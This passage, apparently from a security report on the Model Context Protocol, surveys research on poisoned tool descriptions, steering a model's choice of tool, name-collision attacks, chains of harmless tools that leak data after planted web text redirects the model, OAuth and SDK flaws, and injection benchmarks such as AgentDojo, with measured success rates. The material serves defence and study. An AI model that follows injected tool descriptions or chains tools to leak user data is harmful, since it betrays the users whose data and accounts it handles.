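Suppose a tool's description is "Returns a random fact" and its fingerprint is 7c1e (real fingerprints are much longer). A month later the server sends "Returns a random fact about history", which has the fingerprint 91b0, and the client stops because the fingerprints differ. It would also stop if the new text contained a hidden instruction. But if the hidden instruction was there from the start, the client stores the fingerprint of the malicious text, and the tool passes every later check as long as the text stays the same. Comparing fingerprints detects changes to the text the user approved, but doesn't show whether that text was safe.

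Pinning tool descriptions would therefore have caught the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration, but neither of the Cursor attacks. It would also have missed postmark-mcp, where only the code changed. Pinning the whole package would have kept existing users on a clean version, but anyone whose first install was version 1.0.16 would have pinned the malicious one. With a remote server, the client never receives the code, so it can pin only the descriptions.

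When a fingerprint changes, the client has to respond. Trail of Bits recommends "trust on first use", in which the client accepts the tools it sees at first and alerts the user when a new one appears or a description changes. Most changes will be ordinary updates, so if alerts are frequent, users may click through them as carelessly as they do other approval prompts. Showing only the words that changed would make the decision easier, but the user would still have to judge whether they are safe.

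*ETDI* (Bhatt, 2025) proposes adding cryptographic identity checks to MCP, along with tool definitions that nobody can change without issuing a new version. If clients had checked signatures, they could have found that postmark-mcp didn't come from Postmark, but a valid signature doesn't prove that the developer it identifies is honest.

### Scanning descriptions and checking them against code

Software can also inspect descriptions for hidden instructions before they reach the model. Of the seven clients in the November 2025 tests, five had no such check, and Cline and Gemini CLI had partial ones.

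Poisoned tool descriptions are hard to detect because honest ones are also full of instructions. They tell the model when to use a tool and which arguments to supply, and some developers word them to get their tool chosen over others. Hu and colleagues tried several detectors on 100 of their poisoned descriptions. DataSentinel, a model trained to detect injections, flagged none. A detector that looks for instructions flagged 91, but it also flagged 136 of 159 harmless descriptions, so a client that relied on it would reject most legitimate tools. GPT-4o, acting as the auditor, flagged 11, and the attack's success rate with GitHub's server fell only from 62.64% to 55.38%.

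Combining several checks did better in tests by Jamshidi and colleagues, who verified that tool descriptions hadn't changed, had a second model vet the text, and applied rules while the agent ran. The share of trials with unsafe calls fell from as much as 36% to 15%. The researchers wrote both the tools and the attacks, so the result may not carry over to real servers.

Song and colleagues use a language model to summarise what a tool's code does without relying on the tool's description. The model then compares the summary with the description and flags any described action that the code doesn't support, such as reading a private key when the code only adds two numbers.

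The test covered 503 tools, 377 of them poisoned. With the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, the method classified 93.8% correctly, missing 3.5% of the poisoned tools and wrongly flagging 12.7% of the harmless ones. Most of the false alarms came from tools whose descriptions covered more than their simple test code did. A detector that flagged every tool would have scored about 75%, so the 93.8% accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Accuracy also depended heavily on the model, falling to 23.1% with the older and weaker Vicuna-7B.

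False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where most tools are harmless. Huang and colleagues cite a survey of 1,899 open-source servers that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them. If the same share of 1,000 tools were poisoned, the method would catch about 53 of the 55 bad ones and wrongly flag about 120 good ones, so roughly seven in ten alarms would be false. That may be acceptable for a registry whose staff review each alarm, but probably not for a client that interrupts its users with each one.

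The method needs the source code, so it can't check a remote server that reveals only its descriptions. It also assumes that the code is harmless and the description is the problem. The tests didn't cover cases like postmark-mcp, where the code was harmful and the description was not. An attacker who controls the code could also add comments to mislead the model that summarises it.

Hu and colleagues conclude that a host should judge tool descriptions and also check each call that results, for example by requiring separate permission before data from one server goes to another. They didn't test this, but such a check, unlike a scanner, doesn't have to recognise the attacker's wording.

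## How a model's choice of tool can be steered

If a model picks a malicious tool, the attacker's server receives the arguments and controls the result, so the tool can do harm without hidden commands. Attackers can try to use a tool's name or description to get the model to pick it. Text from a web page can also steer the model towards calling legitimate tools in a harmful sequence.

### How an agent narrows down its tools

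The simplest host puts every tool description in the model's context and lets the model choose. This works badly when there are many tools. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025), a survey of 1,470 MCP servers, found that most offered four tools or fewer, but GitHub's had 91 and the largest had 256. At the time, OpenAI accepted at most 128 tools at once and suggested fewer than 20. Zapier, a company that connects web services, advertised 30,000 tools.

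Agents with large tool libraries often choose a tool in two steps. A program called a retriever scores every tool's description against the user's request and keeps the k highest-scoring ones. The model then reads only those k descriptions and picks a tool.

To compute the scores, an encoder turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. A common score for a request q and a description d is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

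cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. For example, if q = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3), the score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, though real vectors have hundreds of entries or more. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

Suppose a user asks whether they will need an umbrella in Oslo tomorrow. The library has four tools, and k is 2. Someone then publishes a fifth tool, `rain_alerts`. The scores here are invented.

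| Tool | Score | Kept at first | Kept after the new entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rain_alerts` (new) | 0.83 | Not yet published | Yes |
| `shop_search` | 0.71 | Yes | Yes |
| `weather_forecast` | 0.64 | Yes | No |
| `city_guide` | 0.40 | No | No |
| `currency_converter` | 0.08 | No | No |

At first the retriever keeps two tools, `weather_forecast` and the shop search, which it includes because the request mentions an umbrella. The model correctly chooses `weather_forecast`, since the user wants a forecast. Adding `rain_alerts` pushes `weather_forecast` into third place, so the retriever no longer passes it to the model. A more capable model wouldn't help, because `rain_alerts` is now the only weather tool available to it.

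Retrievers often fail to rank the right tool first. On MetaTool, a benchmark for tool choice, *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) found that the tool with the description closest to the request was the right one for only 67% of requests. This is a good reason to keep several candidates, but it also means a malicious entry can be included without ranking first.

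### An attack on both steps

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the security conference NDSS in 2026, tested whether the retriever would return a single malicious tool entry and the model would then choose it. In the tests, the attacker could publish a tool but had no access to the rest of the library, the retriever, the model or the users' requests.

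The researchers tested two versions of the attack on eight models. They used two libraries of benign tools, MetaTool with 199 and ToolBench with 9,650. For each library, they chose seven tasks and prepared 100 differently worded requests per task. The retriever kept five tools for each request.

The malicious entry reached the top five for every MetaTool request and for at least 95% of ToolBench requests. With the more successful version, GPT-4o then chose the malicious tool for 96.4% of MetaTool requests and 85.1% of ToolBench requests. The lowest rate for any model was 70%, for Claude 3 Haiku on ToolBench. All eight models are old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

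Hand-written injections did much worse, mainly because a description full of commands doesn't resemble a request about the weather, so the retriever rarely keeps it. The best of five types succeeded against GPT-4o in about 32% of cases. Reducing k, the number of entries the retriever keeps, gave little extra protection. In a test on one job, the model still chose the malicious tool 89% of the time when k was 1.

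Shi and colleagues also tried two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to ignore instructions that appear in data. The attack still succeeded in 87% to 99.7% of cases, probably because the tool descriptions contained no obviously out-of-place instruction for the model to ignore. One detector found none of the malicious descriptions, and the best result was three found out of seven. These detection rates are rough because there were only seven malicious descriptions per library and version.

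### Preferences between equivalent tools

Ordinary advertising language can sway a model's choice of tool. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of tools with the same function and arguments, and edited the description of one tool in each pair. Adding one sentence that praised the tool and urged its use made GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B use it more than seven times as often as the unedited tool. Combining several edits raised the ratio to about 12 to 1 for GPT-4.1 and 11 to 1 for Qwen.

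The researchers showed each pair in both orders because a tool's position also affects the model's choice. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

GPT-4.1 handled about as many requests correctly with the altered descriptions as without them, so a user would have had little reason to notice the change. Banning persuasive descriptions would also be hard, because some of what persuades a model is good documentation. MCP's guidance recommends usage examples, and GPT-4.1 used a tool with an example 13% more than an otherwise identical tool without one. Qwen used it 60% more. Faghih and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is that nothing ties a description to what the tool does. They suggest giving models a record of how each tool has behaved in past use.

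Models also have preferences that nobody set out to create. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, gave seven models ten groups of five interchangeable services, such as weather forecasts, with 100 requests per group. They measured bias as the distance between a model's choices and an even split:

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Here K is the number of services and Pᵢ is the share of requests that went to service i. If one of five services gets 60% of the requests and the others get 10% each, δ is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, so 40% of the requests would have to move to make the split even. The models' average δ ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. How closely a service's description matched the request was the best predictor of which service a model chose, though it explained only part of the pattern.

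Blankenstein and colleagues propose filtering the list to relevant tools and then choosing among them at random. This greatly reduced the bias and is fairer to honest providers. It is a weak security measure, however, because a malicious tool that passes the filter as one of five would still get a fifth of the calls. Random choice also cannot favor the best service.

An attacker can profit from steering a model's choice of tool without stealing anything. *MPMA* (2025) studies a provider who publishes a paid MCP server and manipulates its name and description to earn more from usage fees or advertising. Some MCP tools already return advertisements. *Ads for Agents* (2026) confirmed 101,363 MCP endpoints and measured the advertising in their tools' results.

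### When tools share a name

MCP requires tool names to be unique within a server but not across servers. Microsoft found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool, and 32 servers had a tool called `search`. Many collisions only cause tool calls to fail. In *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a Cursor user describes asking for a file from the note-taking app Obsidian. Cursor instead called GitHub's tool of the same name, which required an argument that Obsidian doesn't use.

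The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that attackers can exploit the same confusion. Some systems automatically look up tool names in public registries or local modules, and the result can be unpredictable when similar names exist in both. The NSA says that attackers have used this to get their own code loaded, and that clients often have no way to specify a unique tool. It doesn't name an affected product. The study it cites, *Mind Your Server*, now has a new title and concerns a different problem, chains of non-malicious tools.

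Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) provide better evidence in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*. They connected each of five models to two servers. The honest server had a tool for fetching and storing a dataset, and the attacker's server had a tool that copied some or all of the honest tool's features. They ran 50 trials per model in each condition. The first figure in the table is the share of trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool, and the second is the share in which it asked the user or declined to choose.

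| Features of the attacker's tool | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same name only | 0% / 2% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 20% | 2% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Same name and description | 0% / 22% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 46% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Same name, compatible arguments | 0% / 22% | 28% / 0% | 60% / 22% | 12% / 0% | 40% / 0% |
| Same name and description, compatible arguments | 6% / 94% | 100% / 0% | 84% / 16% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
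| Different name, compatible arguments, description claiming official approval | 0% / 22% | 50% / 0% | 42% / 56% | 4% / 0% | 20% / 0% |

The models almost never chose an attacker's tool that shared only its name with the trusted tool, but they nearly always chose one that was a full copy. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5, which usually replied with a question. Three models chose the attacker's tool every time, even though half of the requests stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider. Naming a provider gives a user little protection if the model can't identify which tool belongs to that provider.

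The 100% rates might be quite different in another set-up. A model choosing blindly between two near-identical tools should pick the attacker's about half the time, so something else, perhaps the order of the list, probably influenced the choice.

Anbiaee and colleagues say the closest precedent is software packages, where attackers also exploit confusion over names. People who run package and update systems learned that a familiar name doesn't prove who published something, so they now authenticate publishers and use signatures and public logs. MCP doesn't require equivalent safeguards for tools.

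### Chaining honest tools into a leak

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), previously titled *Mind Your Server*, describes an attack in which none of the servers is malicious. Instead, an outsider's text in a web page or message steers the model from one tool to the next. The researchers collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from three public directories. They looked for tools that could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out, which are the three conditions for a leak.

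A language model flagged 5,666 tools based on their descriptions, and reviewers checked its work. The researchers then ran these tools and confirmed that 1,062, or 8.7% of all the tools studied, could do at least one of the three things. These tools were spread over 370 servers, and only two servers could do all three on their own. The true numbers may be higher, because about 30% of servers needed accounts that the researchers couldn't easily get.

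To test combinations, the researchers built ten chains of three tools and ran each chain ten times in Cursor with automatic approval. Nine of the chains spanned different servers. Data leaked in 36 of the 100 runs, and nine of the ten chains leaked at least once. The chain that never leaked data combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming music collections. Zhao, Hou and colleagues suggest that the model was less likely to link tools with so little in common.

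Results varied widely by model in a further test of one chain across several clients. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek R1 leaked data in 45 of 60 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75. The attacks used three fixed styles of prompt, so the perfect scores don't show how those two models would do against an attacker who adapts.

### Unique tool identifiers

The easiest fix for name collisions is to put the server's name in front of the tool's. Claude Code adds such a prefix, and *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent adopted a consistent scheme in April 2026. Microsoft wants MCP itself to define one. Prefixes should prevent accidents like the one with Obsidian while barely reducing flexibility. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, instead stops with an error, so a developer must resolve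 the clash before combining two servers that both offer `search`.

Prefixes offer less protection against a deliberate attacker. In the last row of the table, the names already differed. When Anbiaee and colleagues repeated that condition with five different names, the attacker's tool was still chosen in between 20% and 70% of trials with every model except Claude Sonnet 5, which never chose it. They argue that clients should tie each tool to a verified provider. The postmark-mcp package shows why verification matters, since a prefix taken from its name would have looked genuine.

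A client that enforces which provider is used is somewhat less convenient, because it can't automatically switch to an equivalent service when the chosen one is down, and because somebody has to decide in advance which provider to trust for each job.

### Curated registries

The attack by Shi and colleagues works only if the malicious tool gets into the library. The NSA advises organisations to choose maintained projects, review server code strictly, and list approved servers in an internal registry with their versions and known problems. These steps would keep the malicious tool out, provided the reviewers examine the code and the publisher. Reading tool descriptions isn't enough, because the detectors missed many malicious ones.

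Zhao, Hou and colleagues spent about nine minutes per server manually checking what its tools could do. A proper code audit would take much longer, and reviewers would have to repeat it after updates. Users of a curated registry therefore get fewer tools, and later. A registry also does not protect against chains of non-malicious tools. The chain that leaked data in the test across clients began with two of MCP's official servers, which most reviewers would surely have approved.

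### Fixed tool lists

A host can also give the model a short, fixed list of tools for each task. With no retriever, a newly published tool can't displace a legitimate one, and leaving out every tool that can send data out breaks the chains that Zhao, Hou and colleagues built. Short lists may also improve the agent's performance on ordinary tasks, since Microsoft cites tests in which very large tool sets cut some models' performance by up to 85%. None of these studies measured how much a fixed list reduces attacks, so the security benefit is inferred from how the attacks work.

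A fixed list prevents the agent from finding tools nobody expected it to need. An assistant given only the tools for summarising email, for example, can't open a shared document that a message refers to. The NSA calls dynamic tool discovery a hallmark of MCP's flexibility, but recommends caution unless the client can verify a tool's origin or check authorisation. Fixing the list would make little difference for many servers, as only 226 of the 1,470 in Microsoft's survey declared that their tool lists could change. It would limit open-ended assistants more, because their users don't say in advance what the task will be. Having a model pick the list for each request would bring back the selection step that the fixed list was meant to remove.

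## Authorization failures and software flaws in servers

Attackers can exploit many weaknesses in MCP servers without deceiving a model. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a guide for security testers, describes an MCP server as a web API with the same weaknesses as any other. The server accepts requests from any program that can send them, so an attacker can call its tools without going through the agent. Some servers, for instance, hide a tool from certain users but still run it if one of them calls it.

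### How OAuth works in MCP

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The user logs in and approves the access, and the application receives a token, a string of characters that it sends with each later request. A token may allow only certain actions and usually expires, while anyone with the password can do whatever the user can. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, says that an agent using OAuth also doesn't need a long-lived API key.

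MCP's first version left authorization entirely to developers. The protocol added OAuth in March 2025, according to *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026). An authorization server, which may belong to a different company from the MCP server, issues the tokens. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the authorization server establishes who the user is and what access they have granted, while the MCP server checks each token and applies its own rules.

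To connect to an MCP server, a client typically starts by sending a request without a token. The server rejects the request and points the client to the authorization server. The client then opens the login page in the user's browser. Once the user approves, the browser passes a short-lived code back to the client, which exchanges it for a token.

Tokens carry scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) tells clients to request only the scopes they need, but some of its other rules could produce broad tokens. If a server refuses a request without naming the required scope, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, which is safe only if the developer kept that list short. When a later call needs more scopes, the client asks for a new token that covers both the old and new ones. An agent that does many kinds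 of work therefore tends to accumulate permissions.

OAuth doesn't stop prompt injection, because the client attaches the user's valid token to a call whoever's text prompted it.

### The consent flaw in proxy servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guidance describes a flaw in proxy servers that connect MCP clients to another company's service. The service treats the proxy as a single application with one fixed ID. After a user approves that application once, the service stores a cookie in the user's browser and may not ask for approval again. The proxy also lets any new MCP client register with it.

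An attacker can register a client and send the user a link that starts a login for it. The user only has to click the link. The browser still has the cookie, so the company skips its consent page, and the proxy sends the resulting code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can then use the service as that user. The proxy is a confused deputy because the attacker's client benefits from the approval the user gave to the proxy.

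The guidance requires a proxy to keep its own list of the clients each user has approved, and to ask the user to approve any new client before contacting the other company. The consent page must show the client's name, the permissions and the address that will receive the tokens.

A proxy's consent page doesn't protect users if the proxy fails to check who gave consent. Mondoo's *GHSA-rww4-4w9c-7733* describes this flaw in OAuthProxy, a component of FastMCP, a library for building MCP servers. An attacker could start a login, give consent in their own browser, and pass the next step to a victim who had used the server with GitHub before. GitHub skipped its own consent page, and OAuthProxy didn't check that the victim's browser was the one that had just given consent. To prevent this, Model Context Protocol's guidance says the proxy must mark the browser only after the user approves, and check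 for that mark when the login returns.

### Tokens issued for another service

An MCP server may check that a token is genuine but not which service it was issued for. An attacker who obtains a token for one service can then use it at another. The damage spreads if the server forwards the token to a downstream service. That service may treat the token as already checked, and its logs may record the wrong caller, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

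The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to state which server they want a token for and servers to reject tokens meant for other servers. A server that calls another service must use a separate token for that service and must not pass on the token it received.

Popular libraries have nevertheless got this wrong. GCVE's *GHSA-5H2M-4Q8J-PQPJ* (2026), published in March, describes how FastMCP ignored the client's choice of server and issued tokens for a general base address, so a token for one server could work at another. In October, the maintainers of MCP's official TypeScript software development kit (SDK) disclosed that servers built with it accepted tokens issued for other services. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) notes that to fix this, developers have to change a setting as well as install the new version.

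### Requests to internal addresses

During an OAuth login, the client fetches several addresses that the MCP server supplies. A malicious server can supply an address inside the client's network, which makes the client send a request from behind the firewall. This attack is called server-side request forgery. Clients that run in a data centre are especially exposed, because many cloud providers offer an internal address from which programs can obtain credentials.

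The Model Context Protocol requires clients deployed on a server to consider this risk and take suitable precautions, but lets developers choose which ones. It recommends requiring HTTPS, blocking private addresses and checking every redirect. Checking an address once may not be enough, since a domain name can point to a harmless machine during the check and to an internal one a moment later. The guidance therefore also suggests sending these requests through a proxy that blocks internal destinations.

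Attackers can also exploit flaws outside OAuth. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* lists a 2026 flaw in the official Python SDK, in which the client fetched addresses that a server had placed in the schema for a tool's output. The July revision of MCP forbids fetching such addresses automatically. GitLab also lists a related flaw in which the client followed redirects to any host and sent its custom headers there, including any API key they contained.

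### Guessable state handles

If a server accepts a state handle, such as a basket's ID, without checking who sent it, an attacker who guesses a handle can read or change another user's data. The guidance recommends storing the data under both the handle and the user ID from the verified token, so that a lookup returns nothing if a different user submits the handle.

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that prompt injection can plant or read a handle, which then works as a credential. The handle works this way only on servers that don't check who owns it. Even with that check, injected text can still lead a user's own agent to misuse that user's handle.

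Handles replaced sessions, which had the same weakness. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* describes a flaw in the Python SDK that let one logged-in client send messages into another's session if it knew the session ID. The IDs were random, so an attacker had to find one, for example in a log. *CVE-2026-52869* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity of 7.1 out of 10. Version 1.27.2 fixed it by recording who created each session. Stateless servers never had the flaw, but every developer who uses handles now has to write a similar check.

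### Local servers with the user's full privileges

An attacker can exploit a local server's full privileges by putting a harmful start-up command in a configuration that users copy, or by hiding malicious code in the server itself. A web page can also sometimes reach a poorly protected server that the user has left running. In each case, the attacker may be able to run commands as the user without the user noticing.

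The Model Context Protocol requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the exact command in full, warn that it will run code on the machine, and wait for approval. It only recommends running the server in a sandbox, so a client can follow every binding rule and still give a local server access to all the user's files. Many people also install servers with few precautions. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, surveyed 127 installation guides and found that 73% contained instructions to run code directly from a GitHub address without verifying it.

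MCP Inspector, MCP's own tool for testing servers, had a flaw of this kind. Part of the program launches local servers on request. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), this part didn't check who was making the request, so an attacker could use it to run commands on the developer's machine. NIST classifies the cause as missing authentication. The flaw has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, and the attacker needed no account. Version 0.14.1 fixed it in June 2025.

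### Flaws in the official SDKs in 2026

A mistake in an SDK affects many servers at once, because developers build on the same code. In July, OSV's *CVE-2026-59950* (2026) recorded that the WebSocket transport, one way of connecting to servers built with the Python SDK, did not check where connection requests came from. Without this check, a server cannot easily recognise a request that an unrelated website has triggered in the user's browser. The flaw has a severity of 7.6, though it affected only this transport, which the maintainers had already deprecated. They fixed the flaw in version 1.28.1.

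A flaw in the official MCP Python SDK, disclosed in September, put the client's OAuth credentials at risk. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that a malicious server could redirect part of the OAuth exchange to itself. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 of the SDK fix the flaw.

The security researcher felixbillieres describes how a malicious server can exploit a flaw in an MCP SDK to steal a token. The server sends the user to the real login page of a provider such as Google, but gives the client a different address for exchanging the authorization code. The user sees nothing wrong because the login page is genuine. The client then sends the attacker everything needed to obtain a token. According to the researcher, the SDK never checked that the login settings it received came from the provider they named.

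On 20 October, the maintainers of the TypeScript SDK published five advisories. One of the most severe flaws could let one client receive responses meant for another. Developers have to install version 2.3.0 of the server package and change their own code. KIberblick reports that three of the five flaws need more than an update, so an organisation that checks only version numbers could wrongly conclude that its servers are safe. Servers that run locally and communicate through standard input and output were not vulnerable.

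### The dispute over launching local servers

A host starts a local server by running a command from its configuration. The official SDKs provide a function for this, which runs whatever command it receives. The company OX Security found applications that let other people supply part of that configuration, in some cases through a web page with no login. Those people could run commands on the machine running the application.

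OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this "an architectural design decision" rather than a traditional coding error. The company says it ran commands on six live platforms and placed a test entry standing in for malware in 9 of 11 MCP registries. It wants the SDKs to run only commands declared in a manifest or on an approved list, so that one change would protect every application built on them.

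Anthropic declined to change the design and told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected", Tom's Hardware reports. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes a longer reply from Anthropic, which says that "this design does represent a secure default". According to OX Security, Anthropic also considers developers responsible for checking the input. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* says that "expected" is the only word Anthropic put on the record, and that the rest comes from OX Security. The developers of LangChain and FastMCP, two libraries that use this mechanism, gave similar replies.

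The MCP project's security policy reflects the same general view. A malicious local server can already run any code once the user starts it, so the SDK doesn't try to protect the client from it. Model Context Protocol states that the local connection "is not a sandbox". This is reasonable for a server the user chose, but it is a weaker answer to OX Security's main complaint, which is about outsiders choosing what the host launches.

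A list of approved commands in the SDK would probably have stopped some of these attacks, but OX Security itself found that attackers could bypass such a list in an application called Upsonic. Upsonic allowed common package tools, which can be made to run other code through their arguments. Many legitimate MCP servers start through the same tools, so a list strict enough to be safe would block many of them.

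The size of the problem is also uncertain. OX Security, which sells software that detects the pattern, gives an upper estimate of 200,000 vulnerable installations, while flyingpenguin says the company confirmed 7,374 public servers. But the individual flaws were real enough for some vendors to fix, and three of the ten products on OX Security's list had patches when it published.

### Three weaknesses in the protocol

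OX Security found flaws in particular programs, while Maloyan and Namiot looked for weaknesses that would affect any program following the MCP specification and identified three.

Servers declare their own capabilities, and clients can't verify the declarations. A server that at first offers only data could later try to use other features. Maloyan and Namiot consider this a violation of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions it needs.

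The second weakness concerns sampling, a feature that lets a server ask the host's model to generate text. The server can label its request as a message from the user, and the specification didn't require hosts to show the difference between these requests and the user's own messages. None of the three hosts examined (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue) showed it.

The last weakness is that all servers share one context, so a malicious server's response can lead the model to misuse a trusted server's tool.

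Maloyan and Namiot measured the effect by running 847 attack scenarios with and without MCP, using five servers and three models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They then repeated the tests with AttestMCP, their proposed extension. It adds signed certificates for capabilities, authenticates each message, labels the origin of sampling requests, and requires the user's permission before data passes between servers. The table gives the attack success rates.

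| Attack | Without MCP | With MCP | With AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in fetched data | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| One server affecting another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The overall rate doubled with MCP. The reason isn't obvious, since the tools, attack texts and prompting strategy were the same in both settings, and a model receives text rather than protocol messages. The difference may come from how the test host arranged the text in the context. If so, another host could produce quite different results with the same protocol. All three models tested are also old.

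Adding servers raised the attack success rate from 47.8% when the malicious server was the only one to 78.3% when it was one of five. Dhamsania attributes a 78.3% rate for five servers to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, but this study is probably the source, since the number and set-up match closely.

The results for AttestMCP may be too favourable. By default, it asks the user before data moves between servers, and its cross-server attack rate is 8.7%. In a separate test, however, asking the user reduced these attacks only to 31.7%, while blocking all such movement reduced them to 8.7%. If AttestMCP's rate came from complete blocking, agents would be much less useful, because they finished only 61.8% of their ordinary tasks under blocking, against 94.2% with no restriction. Maloyan and Namiot also assumed that users would read each permission request carefully, and they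 didn't test attackers who tried to get around the extension.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

The revision of 28 July addressed a mix-up attack, in which a malicious authorization server gets the client to send it a code that a legitimate server issued. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) explains that MCP is prone to this because an MCP host may deal with many servers, each with its own login provider, whereas OAuth developed around many applications sharing one provider.

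Model Context Protocol clients must now record which authorization server they expect a response from before they open the browser. If the response includes the issuer's name, the client must compare it with the recorded one and stop if they differ. Authorization servers should include the name but don't have to. If a server omits the name and hasn't advertised that it sends one, the client continues without the check. The protocol's maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a future revision.

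According to the specification, the comparison also gives no protection if the client took the expected issuer from a source it hadn't validated. This validation is the step that felixbillieres found missing, so a client could add the new check and still be open to theft.

Another rule ties a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes, clients must store credentials under that server's name, must not use them with another authorization server, and must register again if an MCP server switches authorization servers. Previously, a client might have presented credentials from a legitimate authorization server to a malicious one.

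The revision also discourages the open registration that the proxy consent attack relies on. Clients should now identify themselves with a document at a web address they control. The authorization server can check this document, but it has to fetch it from an address chosen by a stranger, so it needs the same precautions against internal requests as clients do. Open registration still works for now.

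Sampling is also deprecated. Model Context Protocol (2026) says it will keep working for at least twelve months but that new software shouldn't adopt it. Servers that need a model can call a model provider directly. Until sampling is removed, a server may send sampling requests only while it is handling a request from the client, according to Model Context Protocol's announcement of the release candidate. Removing sampling will eventually prevent the attack that had the highest success rate in Maloyan and Namiot's tests. The list of changes includes nothing comparable for the other two weaknesses they identified, and no restriction on the commands that launch local servers.

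People who build servers and hosts must do much of the remaining work. They decide whether to require authorization, and they have to check who owns each handle and whom each token was issued for. Kale adds a risk from MCP Apps, an extension that lets servers send interactive pages for the host to display. If an attacker stores a harmful script through a tool, the script might run when another user opens the page. Hosts display these pages in a sandbox, which limits the damage.

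A session ID never proved who was calling, and PortSwigger lists using one for that purpose as a vulnerability. Kale therefore overstates what sessions did in arguing that the revision moved responsibility for security from the protocol to developers.

### Surveys of servers

Individual advisories don't show how common such flaws are. *MCP at First Glance* (2025) examined 1,899 open-source servers with automated scanners and found general software vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. Huang and colleagues took their rate for tool poisoning from the same survey. The true rates could be higher or lower, because scanners miss some flaws and report others that don't exist. They are also poorly suited to finding authorization errors, because code that lacks a check often looks like ordinary working code.

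Later surveys have mostly counted servers that anyone can reach. Kale cites a Censys scan from late April 2026 that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet. According to Muncaster's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (2026), OX Security analysed more than 15,000 servers and reported security shortcomings.

*MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives the newest figure, reported on 2 December: 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication. Comparing this with the 7.2% in the earlier survey can't show a trend, because that survey looked for flaws in code rather than missing authentication.

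A missing login isn't always a flaw. A server that searches public documentation has little need for authentication, while one that reads a company's customer records does need it. The 53% figure counts every server without authentication, whatever its tools can do, so it is a poor measure of how many are dangerous.

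## How often injection through fetched data succeeds

A server with sound code and a proper login can still pass a hostile web page to a model. Published success rates for this attack range from under 1% to 100%. Much of that variation comes from how researchers design their tests.

### The parts of a test

Many tests follow the design of AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. AgentDojo simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel service and a bank. Each test combines a user task with an injection task. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while text planted in that file tells the agent to send money to someone else. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 tests. After each run, ordinary code inspects the environment, including any bank transfers, to see which of the two tasks the agent completed.

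Testing an agent with and without planted text produces three figures: the share of user tasks it completes without an attack, the share it completes with planted text present, and the attack success rate. The attack success rate is hard to interpret without the other two. An agent that refuses to open files has an attack success rate of zero but can't do any task that requires them, and a weak agent can look safe because it fails at the attacker's task just as it fails at the user's.

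Researchers also disagree about what counts as a success. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used AgentDojo tasks to test both automated attacks and human competitors. An automated attack succeeded if the agent completed the injection task, but human competitors also had to get the agent to complete the user's task. If the agent sent money to the attacker but forgot to pay the user's bill, the attack would count as a success only if it was automated.

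### LivePI and its seven channels

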